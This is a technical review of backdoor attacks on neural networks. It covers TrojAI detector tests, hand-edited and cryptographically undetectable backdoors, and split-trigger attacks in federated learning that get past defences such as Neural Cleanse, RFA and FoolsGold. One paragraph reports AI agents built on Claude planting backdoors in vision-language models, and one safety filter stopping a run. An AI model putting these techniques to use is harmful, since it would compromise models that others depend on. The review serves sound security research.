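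## Where trigger recovery fails

Researchers who propose a detector usually test it on backdoors they planted themselves, so they know what kind of trigger to look for. Someone buying a model doesn't know this, so the TrojAI programme tried to put researchers in the buyer's position by running blind tests.

### Blind tests

The US standards institute NIST trained the models and kept the test set secret. Research teams packaged their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran on machines cut off from the internet. Reese and colleagues explain that giving teams the test models would have let people solve cases by hand and would have revealed what the triggers did. For each round, NIST published a training set of similar models, clean and backdoored, for teams to develop their detectors on. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so NIST kept a third set in reserve to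 check whether they had tuned their detectors to the test set.

NIST's models classified synthetic images, each a traffic sign pasted onto a background such as a street scene. A trigger was either a coloured polygon, on the sign or in the background, or a filter that changed the colours of the whole image. One model could have up to four triggers, and some triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. NIST often trained models to ignore a trigger on other classes by adding it to correctly labelled images of those classes. Training models this way roughly halved Neural Cleanse's detection rate when Yang, Miller and Kesidis tried it on CIFAR-10.

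A detector gave each model a probability of having a backdoor. The programme eventually settled on a measure called AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. These are the scores that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion on image classifiers:

| Round | Purdue University | SRI International | Indiana University |
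|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

The AUC differences between Purdue's and SRI's methods are too small to rank them. The December 2020 and February 2021 rounds each had 144 clean and 144 backdoored test models, which gives an AUC near 0.92 a standard error of about 0.017.

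A detector with an AUC of 0.91 still makes many errors. If its scores for clean and backdoored models followed two bell curves of equal width, it could catch about 60% of backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose one in 100 models on a download site has a backdoor. Out of 10,000 models, the detector would flag 60 of the 100 backdoored ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about one alarm in nine would be correct.

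AUC also measures only how well a detector ranks models. A buyer with a single model has nothing to rank it against and needs a reliable probability that it contains a backdoor. The programme also recorded the cross-entropy of the detectors' probabilities, where lower is better and a constant output of 50% would score 0.69. The best inversion detectors in the first four rounds scored between 0.30 and 0.34, equivalent to assigning the right answer a probability of 71% to 74% each time. Indiana's detector scored 6.19 in August 2020. Its ranking was better than chance, but it must often have assigned a high probability to the wrong answer.

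Even these results depended on training sets that a buyer can't match, with between 1,000 and 1,104 models in each of the first four image rounds. The September 2022 round, which had a lower score, offered only 288 training models, some of them transformers. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to a particular round and were very sensitive to changes in the learning rate, the trigger and other settings.

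Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is consistent and small in feature space, so it may miss a complex or adaptive trigger. A colour filter leaves no compact patch to find, and teams in the September 2022 round typically detected filters with surrogate models instead. Inversion can also fail when the trigger looks like an ordinary pattern in the data.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Clean models have triggers too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a patch that works as a trigger in a VGG16 network trained normally on clean data, and finds counterparts of more complex attacks in another clean network. It argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have such natural counterparts, much as ordinary software has unintentional security holes. If a detector flags one of these models as attacked, that is a false alarm, but the model is still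 vulnerable.

TrojAI's evaluators looked for natural triggers among the clean models that at least half of the teams had wrongly called backdoored. There were 7 such models out of 50 in June 2020, 2 out of 72 in August, 11 out of 144 in December and 6 out of 144 in February 2021. In the February round, they differed from the other clean models in only one training setting. On average, NIST had trained them more heavily to resist adversarial examples. But teams did not widely misclassify other clean models with the same setting, and the comparison can't establish a cause.

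The evaluators then tried to create triggers for the finished models of the September 2022 round. They optimised patches of several sizes on both clean and backdoored models. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, about as much as NIST's own polygons. On backdoored models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Of the patches that had an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% and started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to that trigger's target class. One patch on a sign reproduced the effect of a colour filter.

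After the evaluators excluded these rediscoveries, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to mislead. None of the remaining small patches on signs had an attack success rate above 80%, whereas NIST had designed its planted triggers to work almost every time. The evaluators concluded that natural triggers had not distorted the programme's scores.

That conclusion may not extend to other models, because NIST had trained these models, to varying degrees, to resist adversarial examples, which probably weakened their natural triggers. Trigger size also mattered a great deal. A patch 48 pixels wide in the corner of a 256-pixel image acted like a second sign and consistently misled clean models, so a detector that allows large triggers will find many natural ones.

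### Telling a trigger from a feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can distinguish planted triggers from natural ones without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in the ImageNet training set and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these images tended to classify other things as cats when they had hats on them. But collecting many ordinary photographs of cats in hats could have produced a similar training set.

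Existing datasets contain triggers of this kind. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to non-deer CIFAR-10 images made networks more likely to classify them as "deer".

If a feature is any function φ that returns 1 for some images and 0 for the rest, such as "contains a hat", then "contains the trigger" is also a feature, and nothing in the definition marks it as malicious.

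Their argument about training sets also applies to finished models. If an attacker and an innocent collector produce the same training set, the same training run gives the same weights. A program that examines only the weights must then classify both models the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

The argument is strongest for triggers made of ordinary objects. It is weaker for the faint chessboard pattern of Xiang and colleagues, because cameras don't normally brighten every other pixel by 1.3 levels. A defender who relies on this is making an assumption about the data, as Khaddaj and colleagues say every defender must, but the assumption is fairly safe. The defender may also not need to know where a trigger came from. If adding a hat makes the classifier label dogs as cats, that is a fault whether or not anyone planted it, and unlearning can target natural triggers as well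 as planted ones. The argument mainly rules out using the model alone to prove that a supplier planted a backdoor.

Each defence has its own weakness. Neural Cleanse can miss large triggers, and methods that assume poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones can miss clean-label poisoning.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be a network's average output on images with the feature, measured on images outside its training set, when exactly k training images have the feature. The output can be any measure of how well the network predicts the label. The feature's strength is then

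s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

For example, suppose the labelled class has an average probability of 0.30 when ten training images contain a red square and 0.42 when eleven do. The strength of the red square at k = 10 is then 0.12. To estimate such values, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed the labels of those images to one class, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the training set. Their detection algorithm uses an approximation that needs less computation, and removes the images that seem to contain the strongest feature.

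One recovery method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. The rationale is that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to look for the attacker's choice first. But an attacker whose images must pass inspection may prefer a faint pattern to a more effective but visible feature, such as a hat. The method also needs the training set, which a buyer of a finished model usually doesn't have.

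### Backdoors written directly into the weights

Training on poisoned images often teaches a network to respond to a whole family of patterns, which makes a working trigger easier to find. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) avoided this side effect by editing some of the weights of a clean, already trained network instead of training the backdoor into it.

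A typical neuron adds its weighted inputs to a constant, called the bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With suitable weights and bias, it can act as a logical AND, OR or NOT. A chain of such neurons can therefore carry out the rule "if the trigger is present, raise the score of the target class".

The attacker first looks for neurons that the network can do without, by switching each one off and checking the accuracy on a small sample of images. The attacker then picks those whose activity the trigger changes most, and adjusts their weights until their activity on clean and triggered images hardly overlaps. Lowering their biases keeps them inactive on clean images. Suppose a neuron's activity averages 2 on clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 6 on triggered ones. A bias of −3.5 cancels activity up to three standard deviations above the clean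 average, so the neuron's output is zero on nearly all clean images but averages 2.5 on triggered ones. Retraining on clean images then barely changes the edited weights, because they receive no updates when the neuron's output is zero.

On MNIST, the edits lowered the accuracy of a small fully connected network from 97% to 94% or 95%, and both triggers tested had an ASR of 100%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 92% to 91%, with an ASR between 96% and 100% for four triggers. A ResNet-18 kept its 92% accuracy and had an ASR of 100%. Hong and colleagues also adjusted the trigger's pattern to suit each CIFAR-10 network, so this attacker can't use just any pattern.

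In MNIST tests by Hong and colleagues, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in at most 10% of runs when the trigger was a checkerboard larger than 12 × 12 pixels. Editing the weights probably contributed little to this result, because a 12 × 12 patch covers 18% of an MNIST image, the size at which Neural Cleanse's designers found that their method stopped working on ordinary poisoned networks. An 8 × 8 trigger, well below that limit, escaped detection in every run after Hong and colleagues reduced its attack success rate to 93%.

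They also tried to recover triggers with the method of Sun and colleagues, which alters images to mislead the network and looks for conspicuous patches in the result. They cut out 4 × 4 patches and pasted them onto all the test images. They did this on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but not on MNIST. These are the success rates of the recovered patches:

| Dataset and network | Attacker's trigger | Poisoned network | Hand-edited network |
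|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, fully connected | Square | 97% | 19% |
| SVHN, fully connected | Checkerboard | 84% | 18% |
| SVHN, fully connected | Random | 70% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Square | 44% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Checkerboard | 65% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Random | 91% | 13% |
| SVHN, convolutional | Checkerboard | 47% | 23% |
| SVHN, convolutional | Random | 44% | 20% |
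| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Checkerboard | 18% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Random | 14% | 15% |

Patches recovered from poisoned fully connected networks often worked, while those recovered from hand-edited ones rarely did. But in the CIFAR-10 convolutional networks, recovery also failed on the poisoned models, so the low success rates for the hand-edited ones can't be attributed to the editing. The clear CIFAR-10 results therefore come only from fully connected networks, which are an unusual choice for classifying photographs.

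The hand-edited backdoors were not always harder to remove either. After five rounds of retraining on clean images, the three small triggers on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network had an ASR of 88% to 95% in the edited versions and 82% to 90% in the poisoned ones. After fine-pruning, the edited networks had the lower ASR, at 81% to 90% across all four triggers, compared with 93% to 98% for the poisoned networks.

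AI agents can now edit a model's weights directly, which takes skill to do by hand. In November 2026, *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues) reported that agents running on Anthropic's Claude models had put backdoors into five vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The agents did no training and changed less than 0.03% of each model's weights. The triggers changed each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255. The attack success rate was 93% to 100% on models that screen images for unsafe content, and 78% to 100% on models that read text in images. Performance on clean images barely changed, and each attack cost less than $30. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the eight runs.

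Dabholkar and colleagues did not test trigger inversion on these models. They did have an agent inspect the weights without running the models, and it flagged every edited model and no clean ones. The edits had left unusual weights in a few layers. However, the editing agents aimed only to preserve performance on clean images and make the trigger work. An attacker who also tried to hide the edits from an audit might leave less evidence.

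### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Hong and colleagues believe that no defence can stop every backdoor of this kind, just as no program can find every malicious function in compiled software. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that efficient detection is impossible for certain models if some well-known cryptographic problems are as hard as they seem.

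Their definition compares two training procedures for a classifier with the labels −1 and +1. The honest one returns a classifier h. The attacker's returns a classifier h′ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which

h′(x′) = −h′(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell h′ from h noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Goldwasser and colleagues prove one result for a defender who can only submit inputs and another for a defender who can see everything, including the weights and the training data.

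The first result applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a component to the classifier that checks for a valid signature hidden in tiny changes to the input, and reverses the answer if it finds one. A defender who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. Seeing the attacker's triggered inputs wouldn't help, because each signature is valid for only one input. The proof assumes only that the signature scheme is secure, but it doesn't cover a defender who can inspect the model's internals and find the component that checks signatures.

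The second result covers that defender, but for far fewer models. One of these is a classifier built on random Fourier features. It computes many values of the form

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where the gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that training never changes. Training only chooses the weights with which the classifier adds these values up, and the answer is the sign of the total. The attacker follows the training procedure faithfully but rigs the random numbers, so that for one secret pattern s, every gᵢ · s is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an image then moves each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. A feature with the value cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 becomes cos(2π × 0.6) = −0.81. When all the features change sign, so does the answer.

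The trigger s is a small fixed pattern, the kind that most inversion methods look for. But without s, the rigged numbers look like ordinary random ones. A program that could tell them apart would solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (high-dimensional grids of points). Much of modern cryptography relies on the belief that no efficient program can solve these lattice problems. A similar proof for networks with a single hidden layer of random neurons relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of points that are all linked to each other in a random graph.

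These theorems rule out a detector that works on every model. They also limit what a defender can learn by testing for adversarial examples. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in a classifier that resists small changes to its input, no efficient test can distinguish the resistant version from one that the attacker can mislead on every input. But the theorems don't show that the backdoors in MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks are undetectable. The proof for a defender who sees the weights doesn't cover a ResNet, in which training adjusts every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it could extend to other training methods. They also doubt that data poisoning could meet their standard of undetectability, since methods such as spectral signatures can detect it.

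### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may still be able to disable a backdoor that nobody can detect. In one of the three approaches Goldwasser and colleagues discuss, which Hong and colleagues also suggest, the customer demands a mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. The proof would have to cover the random numbers, because the attacker in the Fourier example changes only those. Producing it would take the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. This approach suits a customer who rents computing power better than one who relies on the trainer's expertise.

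The customer could also train the finished model further, but the signature backdoor can survive this. Another option is to add random noise to each input before classifying it, to disrupt the trigger. This works only if there is a limit on how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows the type and amount of noise can design a trigger that survives it, and enough noise to stop a strong trigger may make the classifier useless on clean inputs.

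In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan went further in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They proved that a defender can remove undetectable backdoors in some cases without access to the weights, if the correct answers follow a simple enough mathematical rule. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function f of the input, so that

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. Instead of asking the model about a suspicious input x, the defender picks a random r, asks about x + r and r, and subtracts. If r varies widely enough, both questions look like ordinary random inputs, and the attacker can't arrange for either to contain the trigger. A model that is right on 99% of such inputs gives two right answers at least 98% of the time, and the defender can repeat the procedure with new values of r and take the median.

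The method depends on the true answers, whatever the attacker did to the model. No known rule of this kind links the pixels of a photograph to classes such as frog and truck, so the proof doesn't provide a way to repair a CIFAR-10 classifier.

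## Splitting a trigger among participants in federated learning

Participants in federated learning keep their data private, so one of them can poison its own images without anyone else seeing them. Earlier attacks gave every malicious participant the same trigger. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed a distributed backdoor attack, in which each attacker trains on a different piece of one trigger and the complete trigger is used only on the finished model. They reported that such a backdoor lasted longer and got past defences more easily than one planted by a single attacker with the complete trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) have since questioned whether splitting the trigger explains these advantages (see the next section).

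### One round of training

A server holds the shared model, whose weights are G. In each round it sends G to n participants. Participant i trains the model on its own data, which changes the weights to Lᵢ, and sends back the difference Lᵢ − G, called an update. The server then computes

new G = G + (η / n) Σ (Lᵢ − G),

where η is the server's learning rate. With η = 1, the new model is the plain average of the participants' models. Some systems give more weight to participants with more data.

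Suppose ten participants train a shared model in which one weight is 0.50. Nine are honest and want to raise the weight by 0.01, while an attacker wants to raise it by 0.20. With η = 1, the new value is 0.50 + 0.29 / 10 = 0.529. Averaging shrinks the attacker's change to a tenth of its size, or 0.02, and honest participants can undo it in later rounds.

Federated learning is designed to keep training images on the participants' devices, so the server can't inspect them. The updates it receives reveal little about the images. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) point out in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that participants hold different data and train on small random batches, so honest updates also vary a great deal. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that shows the server only the combined update, which prevents it from comparing one participant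 with another.

An attacker who controls several participants can have much more influence than one who controls a single participant. Fung and colleagues tested this with false labels and no trigger. They trained a simple MNIST classifier with ten honest participants, each holding images of a single digit. One attacker who labelled 1s as 7s caused the final model to classify 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Two attackers raised this to 96.2%.

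### One trigger, four attackers

The trigger in *DBA* consists of four white bars in the upper left corner of the image, two side by side and two below them. On MNIST, each bar is one pixel high and four pixels wide, with gaps of two pixels. On CIFAR-10, the bars are six pixels wide, with gaps of three pixels. Each of the four attackers adds only its own bar to some of its training images and relabels those images as the target class, which is the digit 2 for MNIST and "bird" for CIFAR-10. At test time, the attackers use all four bars together.

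Averaging may explain why this can work. Each attacker trains its own copy of the model until one bar is enough to change the answer, and the server's averaging then weakens that response. Suppose each bar adds only 3 to the raw score for "2" in the shared model, and the true digit's score starts 8 higher. One bar doesn't change the answer, but four bars add 12 and the answer becomes 2. Xie and colleagues show a handwritten 4 that the model still classified as a 4 with any single bar, but as a 2 with all four.

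In the experiments, each of 100 participants held part of the dataset, with an uneven mix of classes, and ten took part in each round. The MNIST network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the CIFAR-10 network was a small version of ResNet-18. In every batch of 64 images, an attacker poisoned 20 on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10. Attackers also trained for longer than honest participants, making ten passes through their data instead of one on MNIST and six instead of two on CIFAR-10.

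Xie and colleagues compared the distributed attack with a single attacker who trained on the complete trigger, keeping the total number of altered pixels nearly equal. On MNIST, four attackers who each alter 4 pixels in 20 images per batch change 320 pixels in total, as does one attacker who alters 16 pixels in 20 images. However, the four attackers together poisoned four times as many images and sent four times as many updates.

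### Repeated attacks and scaled updates

In the repeated attack, all the attackers took part in every round, starting at round 10 on MNIST and round 200 on CIFAR-10, after the model had learned its ordinary task. DBA had a higher ASR than the single-attacker attack on both datasets. The complete trigger also worked better than any one bar, although no participant had trained on it.

Having every attacker take part in every round makes the experiment quicker but is unrealistic. If four of 100 participants are attackers and the server picks ten participants at random each round, it will pick all four attackers about once in 18,700 rounds.

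In the single-shot attack, each attacker sends only one poisoned update, enlarged so that it survives the averaging. If X stands for the weights the attacker wants the shared model to have, the attacker sends γ(X − G) instead of X − G. Xie and colleagues used ten participants per round, a server learning rate of 0.1 and a scale factor γ of 100. The server multiplies each update by η / n, so the attacker's change enters the model with a weight of

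100 × 0.1 / 10 = 1.

In the earlier example, the attacker wants to raise a weight from 0.50 to 0.70. Without scaling, the server would now add only 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. With scaling, the attacker sends a change of 20, and the server adds the full 0.20. The nine honest participants together add only 0.0009, so the shared model is almost exactly the attacker's.

The right factor is therefore n / η, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, derive. (*DBA* prints a formula with η on top, which would shrink the update, but its experiments used 100.)

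If four attackers scaled their updates this way in the same round, the model would move about four times as far as intended. Xie and colleagues found that the attack then performed poorly because the model failed at its ordinary task. On MNIST, they had the attackers take turns, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker sent its update in round 18. Scaling also makes accuracy on clean images dip in the round of the attack, and a server that can see individual updates will easily notice one that is far larger than the rest. A smaller factor may be enough. On CIFAR-10, the ASR passed 90% and barely rose once the factor exceeded 40, although larger factors made the backdoor last longer.

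Both attacks had a high success rate at first. On MNIST, 50 rounds later, the distributed attack's success rate was 89%, while the single attacker's had fallen to 21%. On CIFAR-10, the single attacker's success rate dropped at the start and then rose slowly, which Xie and colleagues attributed to the honest participants' high learning rate. They concluded that splitting the trigger made the backdoor more persistent.

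The appendix by Xie and colleagues gives some reason to doubt DBA's advantage over a single attacker. In one test, the single attacker sent four scaled updates, like the four attackers in DBA, but with a quarter of the usual number of poisoned images in each batch. DBA still did better on MNIST, but the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10. In a second test, the single attacker kept the usual share of poisoned images but used a quarter of its data for each update, and DBA lasted longer on both datasets. Xie and colleagues don't consider the first test entirely fair, since one attacker acts four times while each DBA attacker acts once. But it shows that the outcome can depend on how many updates an attacker sends.

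The trigger's position greatly affected the attack on MNIST. After 40 rounds, *DBA* reports 91.57% with the bars in the upper left corner and 1.45% with them in the middle, where they overlap the digit. It calls these figures accuracies on the ordinary task, but 1.45% is far below chance, so they are probably attack success rates. Moving the bars far apart, into the four corners of the image, also weakened the attack.

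### Getting past RFA and FoolsGold

A server can also limit the influence of suspicious updates when it combines them. Xie and colleagues tested two such methods, RFA and FoolsGold, against the repeated attack without scaling.

RFA, from Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, replaces the average with the geometric median. If w₁ to wₙ are the participants' models and αᵢ their usual weights in the average, this is the point z that minimises

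Σ αᵢ ‖z − wᵢ‖,

where ‖z − wᵢ‖ is the L2 distance between z and participant i's model. For a single number it is the ordinary median. If five participants report 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the average is 22 and the median 3. An outlier can pull the average as far as it likes, but it has little effect on the median as long as corrupted participants hold less than half of the total weight.

RFA finds the median by repeated averaging. It starts from a guess, gives each participant a weight inversely proportional to its distance from the guess, and takes the weighted average as the next guess. Starting from 22 in the example, the next guesses are 8.3 and 4.2. Three rounds are usually enough. Each round needs only a weighted sum, so RFA works with secure aggregation. The participants compute their own weights, though, so Pillutla and colleagues have to assume that attackers compute theirs honestly.

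FoolsGold, the method of Fung and colleagues, looks for participants who push the model in the same direction. It adds up each participant's past updates into a total Hᵢ and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of totals, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In its simplest form, a participant's weight is

αᵢ = 1 − (highest similarity between Hᵢ and any other total).

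FoolsGold then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 and pushes low weights towards 0 and high ones towards 1. Two attackers with a similarity of 0.95 each start with a weight of 0.05. If an honest participant's highest similarity is 0.2, its weight starts at 0.8 and ends at 1, while the attackers' weights end at 0. An extra step protects honest participants who happen to resemble an attacker.

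In tests on MNIST and face images, FoolsGold kept the success rate below 1% when groups of five attackers mislabelled their training data. It did worst against a single attacker, because it detects attackers by the similarity between their updates. It cannot be used with secure aggregation because it needs to see individual updates, and it relies on other defences to handle enlarged updates.

DBA did better than the single attacker under both methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under FoolsGold on MNIST, its ASR at round 30 was 91.55%, against 2.91% for the single attacker. To explain this, Xie and colleagues measured how far each attacker's update lay from RFA's median, and how much weight FoolsGold gave it:

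| Measure | Four attackers, one piece each | One attacker, complete trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Distance under RFA, MNIST | 1.03 to 1.48 | 2.57 |
| Distance under RFA, CIFAR-10 | 148 to 175 | 196 |
| Total weight under FoolsGold, MNIST | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| Total weight under FoolsGold, CIFAR-10 | 1.82 | 0.79 |

They argue that a piece of the trigger changes the model less than the complete trigger does, so each update lies closer to the honest ones and RFA gives it more weight. The average distances fit this explanation, although individual distances varied widely on MNIST. For FoolsGold, their explanation is the attackers' combined weight. On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold cut the weights of three of the four attackers to between 0.26 and 0.37, but the four together still had more than twice the single attacker's weight.

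Much of this advantage could come from the number of attackers. Taking the MNIST distances at face value, RFA would initially give the four attackers together about eight times the single attacker's weight, with a factor of four from their number and about two from their shorter distances. FoolsGold gave the single attacker on MNIST full weight, so down-weighting does not explain why that attack failed. A single attacker is also a poor test of FoolsGold because the defence looks for groups.

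The defence Multi-Krum discards the updates farthest from the others instead of reducing their weight. Against it, DBA worked better than the single-attacker backdoor on CIFAR-10, but neither attack worked well on MNIST. Xie and colleagues suggest that honest participants agree quickly on an easy task, which makes poisoned updates stand out. Conversely, DBA got past RFA and FoolsGold more easily on CIFAR-10 when the participants' data differed more.

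### Overlapping combinations: FCBA

Later attacks still split the trigger into pieces but changed how the attackers divide or distribute them. *ADCA*, which adapts split triggers to training without labels, stated in February 2026 that nobody had yet systematically studied the best way to divide a trigger.

In the full combination backdoor attack (FCBA) of Liu and colleagues, each attacker trains on a different combination of trigger pieces. Four pieces can form 2⁴ − 2 = 14 combinations of one, two or three pieces, so there are 14 attackers, and each sends one scaled update. Many of them train on several pieces together, which is closer to the complete trigger used at test time.

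After 120 further rounds, FCBA had an ASR of 99.52% on MNIST and 79.52% on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.64% and 70.72% for DBA. Liu and colleagues again matched the total number of altered pixels. On MNIST, each of the four DBA attackers poisoned 21 images per batch, while each of the 14 FCBA attackers poisoned 3, with an average of two trigger pieces per image.

To find out what the extra attackers and rounds contributed, they also ran DBA with its poison spread over 14 rounds, once with four attackers and once with 14. Spreading the poison over more rounds made the backdoor last longer, but using more attackers had no consistent effect. They credit FCBA's persistence partly to the combinations and partly to the longer attack.

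### Adaptive pieces: SADBA

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of pieces. With nine pieces, FCBA would need 2⁹ − 2 = 510 attackers, more than the total number of participants in most of these experiments. *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) spreads the combinations evenly over however many attackers there are. With 100 participants and four pieces, it can run with one attacker, while DBA needs four and FCBA 14. These are the minimums for running each attack, and don't imply that one attacker does as well as 14.

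SADBA also adapts to the data. For each image, the attacker looks for the trigger position that brings the image's features closest to those of the target class, and then keeps the poisoned images that push the model most strongly in the backdoor's direction. Attackers who take part in the same round divide their scale factor by their number, which avoids the overshooting that Xie and colleagues saw. They also compare their progress and adjust their training to keep pace. (As printed, the rule speeds up attackers whose loss is below average, who are already ahead, so the inequality is probably the wrong way round.)

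On MNIST with 100 participants, the attack success rate 50 rounds after the attack was about 38% for SADBA with four trigger pieces, 27% for FCBA and 25% for DBA. With nine pieces, it was about 94% for SADBA and 76% for DBA, so the number of pieces mattered more than the choice of attack.

These figures for the older attacks are far below the original ones. Xie and colleagues reported 89% for DBA after the same number of rounds, and Liu and colleagues reported 99.52% for FCBA after more than twice as many. The studies differ in the number of poisoned images and in how the server picks participants, among other things, so ASRs after a given number of rounds can be compared only within a study.

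### Networks without a server: DBA-DFL

Decentralised federated learning has no server, and participants exchange models only with their neighbours in a network, such as a ring. A backdoor fades as it travels because every honest participant averages it with clean models. If the attacker with one piece of the trigger is far from the other attackers, some participants hardly receive that piece.

In *DBA-DFL* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the attackers therefore estimate how far apart they are. Each attacker trains its model to give an unusual picture a false label, such as "ship" for a shark on CIFAR-10, which has no sharks. The other attackers measure how strongly their own models pick up this label during the first 100 passes, and a small trained neural network converts the difference into a distance. The attackers then form groups of near neighbours. Each group divides the whole trigger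 among its members and reshuffles the pieces every round, so each part of the network has all the pieces.

With 40 participants, ten attackers and three groups, this attack reached an ASR of 80.1% under one method of exchanging models and 83.1% under another. Plain DBA, which splits the trigger without regard to position, reached only 65.6% and 71.2%, less than the 78.2% and 76.4% reached with the complete trigger. Under the first method, the ASR of the new attack rose to 81.8% with four groups but fell to 75.2% with five.

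### Fractal pieces: FTDBA

A piece of an ordinary trigger is a weaker signal than the whole, so attackers may have to poison more images. Wang, Shen and Lam (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Threats*, try to avoid this by using a Koch curve as the trigger, a jagged line in which each part is a smaller copy of the whole. In their attack, FTDBA, each attacker's piece keeps the shape of the complete trigger. Exact repetition could make the pattern easier to detect, so the attackers also vary the curve's angles at random, widely at first and less as training goes on.

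On CIFAR-10, with ten attackers among 100 participants, Wang and colleagues report that FTDBA reached an ASR of 92.3% with 1,120 poisoned images, while DBA reached 78.5% with 1,795. Neural Cleanse detected FTDBA 14.9% of the time and DBA 41.7%. However, the paper's text gives 1,250 images for the ASR of 92.3%, and 1,120 for a target of 90%. The paper also claims both that FTDBA needs 62.4% of DBA's images and that it needs 62.4% fewer. The table supports the first claim, which is a reduction of 37.6%.

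## Whether the split or the extra attackers make the attack stronger

DBA's main comparison set four attackers, each with one piece of the trigger, against a single attacker with the complete trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang object in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (November 2026) that this changes both the trigger and the number of attackers, so either change could explain a backdoor that works better or lasts longer. To isolate the effect of splitting, the four attackers with one piece each have to be compared with the same four all using the complete trigger.

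### What earlier studies compared

Lian, Zeng and Wang searched three databases, followed citations, and ended up with nineteen studies of coordinated backdoor attacks in federated learning. None compared a split trigger with the complete trigger while keeping the attackers the same. Twelve gave no results for training by honest participants alone, so they can't show how long a backdoor lasts once the attackers stop. Eight more reports looked relevant, but the team could not assess their full texts.

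Researchers also use DBA as a standard attack for testing new methods. The team read fifteen papers from 2021 to 2025 that do this, eleven about defences and four about other attacks. Four of the fifteen don't state how many participants carried out DBA, and eight don't state whether the attackers took part in every round or only when the server happened to pick them. One paper compares DBA with the complete trigger using the same number of attackers, and three more report results for that setup without presenting it as a comparison. None tests whether a single piece of the trigger still works after the defence. The team chose these papers by hand from leading conferences, so the counts describe common practice there and are not estimates for the whole field.

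*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, had already cast doubt on DBA's advantage. It gave the attacker 10% of the participants in every attack it tested, and let the server pick participants at random. On CIFAR-10, the split trigger had an average ASR of 37.8% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, compared with 58.2% for a complete trigger with the same number of pixels. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%. Dao and colleagues attribute this to timing, because DBA's attackers had all taken part in the same rounds, whereas attackers picked at random contribute their pieces of the trigger at different times.

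### Changing one thing at a time

Lian, Zeng and Wang ran three versions of the attack:

- one attacker with the complete trigger
- four attackers with the complete trigger
- four attackers with one piece each.

Comparing one attacker with four, all using the complete trigger, measures the effect of the extra attackers. Giving those four attackers pieces of the trigger instead measures the effect of splitting it. For each random seed, the three versions used the same division of the data, and the server picked the same participants in the same order.

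The trigger was DBA's group of four bars. As in *DBA*, ten of 100 participants took part in each round. The shared model had already learned its ordinary task when the attack began, and the attackers did not enlarge their updates. In the main setting, the attack lasted 200 rounds, and each attacker took part in about 20 of them. The attackers then left, and honest participants trained for another 100 rounds. In a second setting, the attack lasted 20 rounds and all four attackers took part in every round, so the expected number of poisoned updates was the same.

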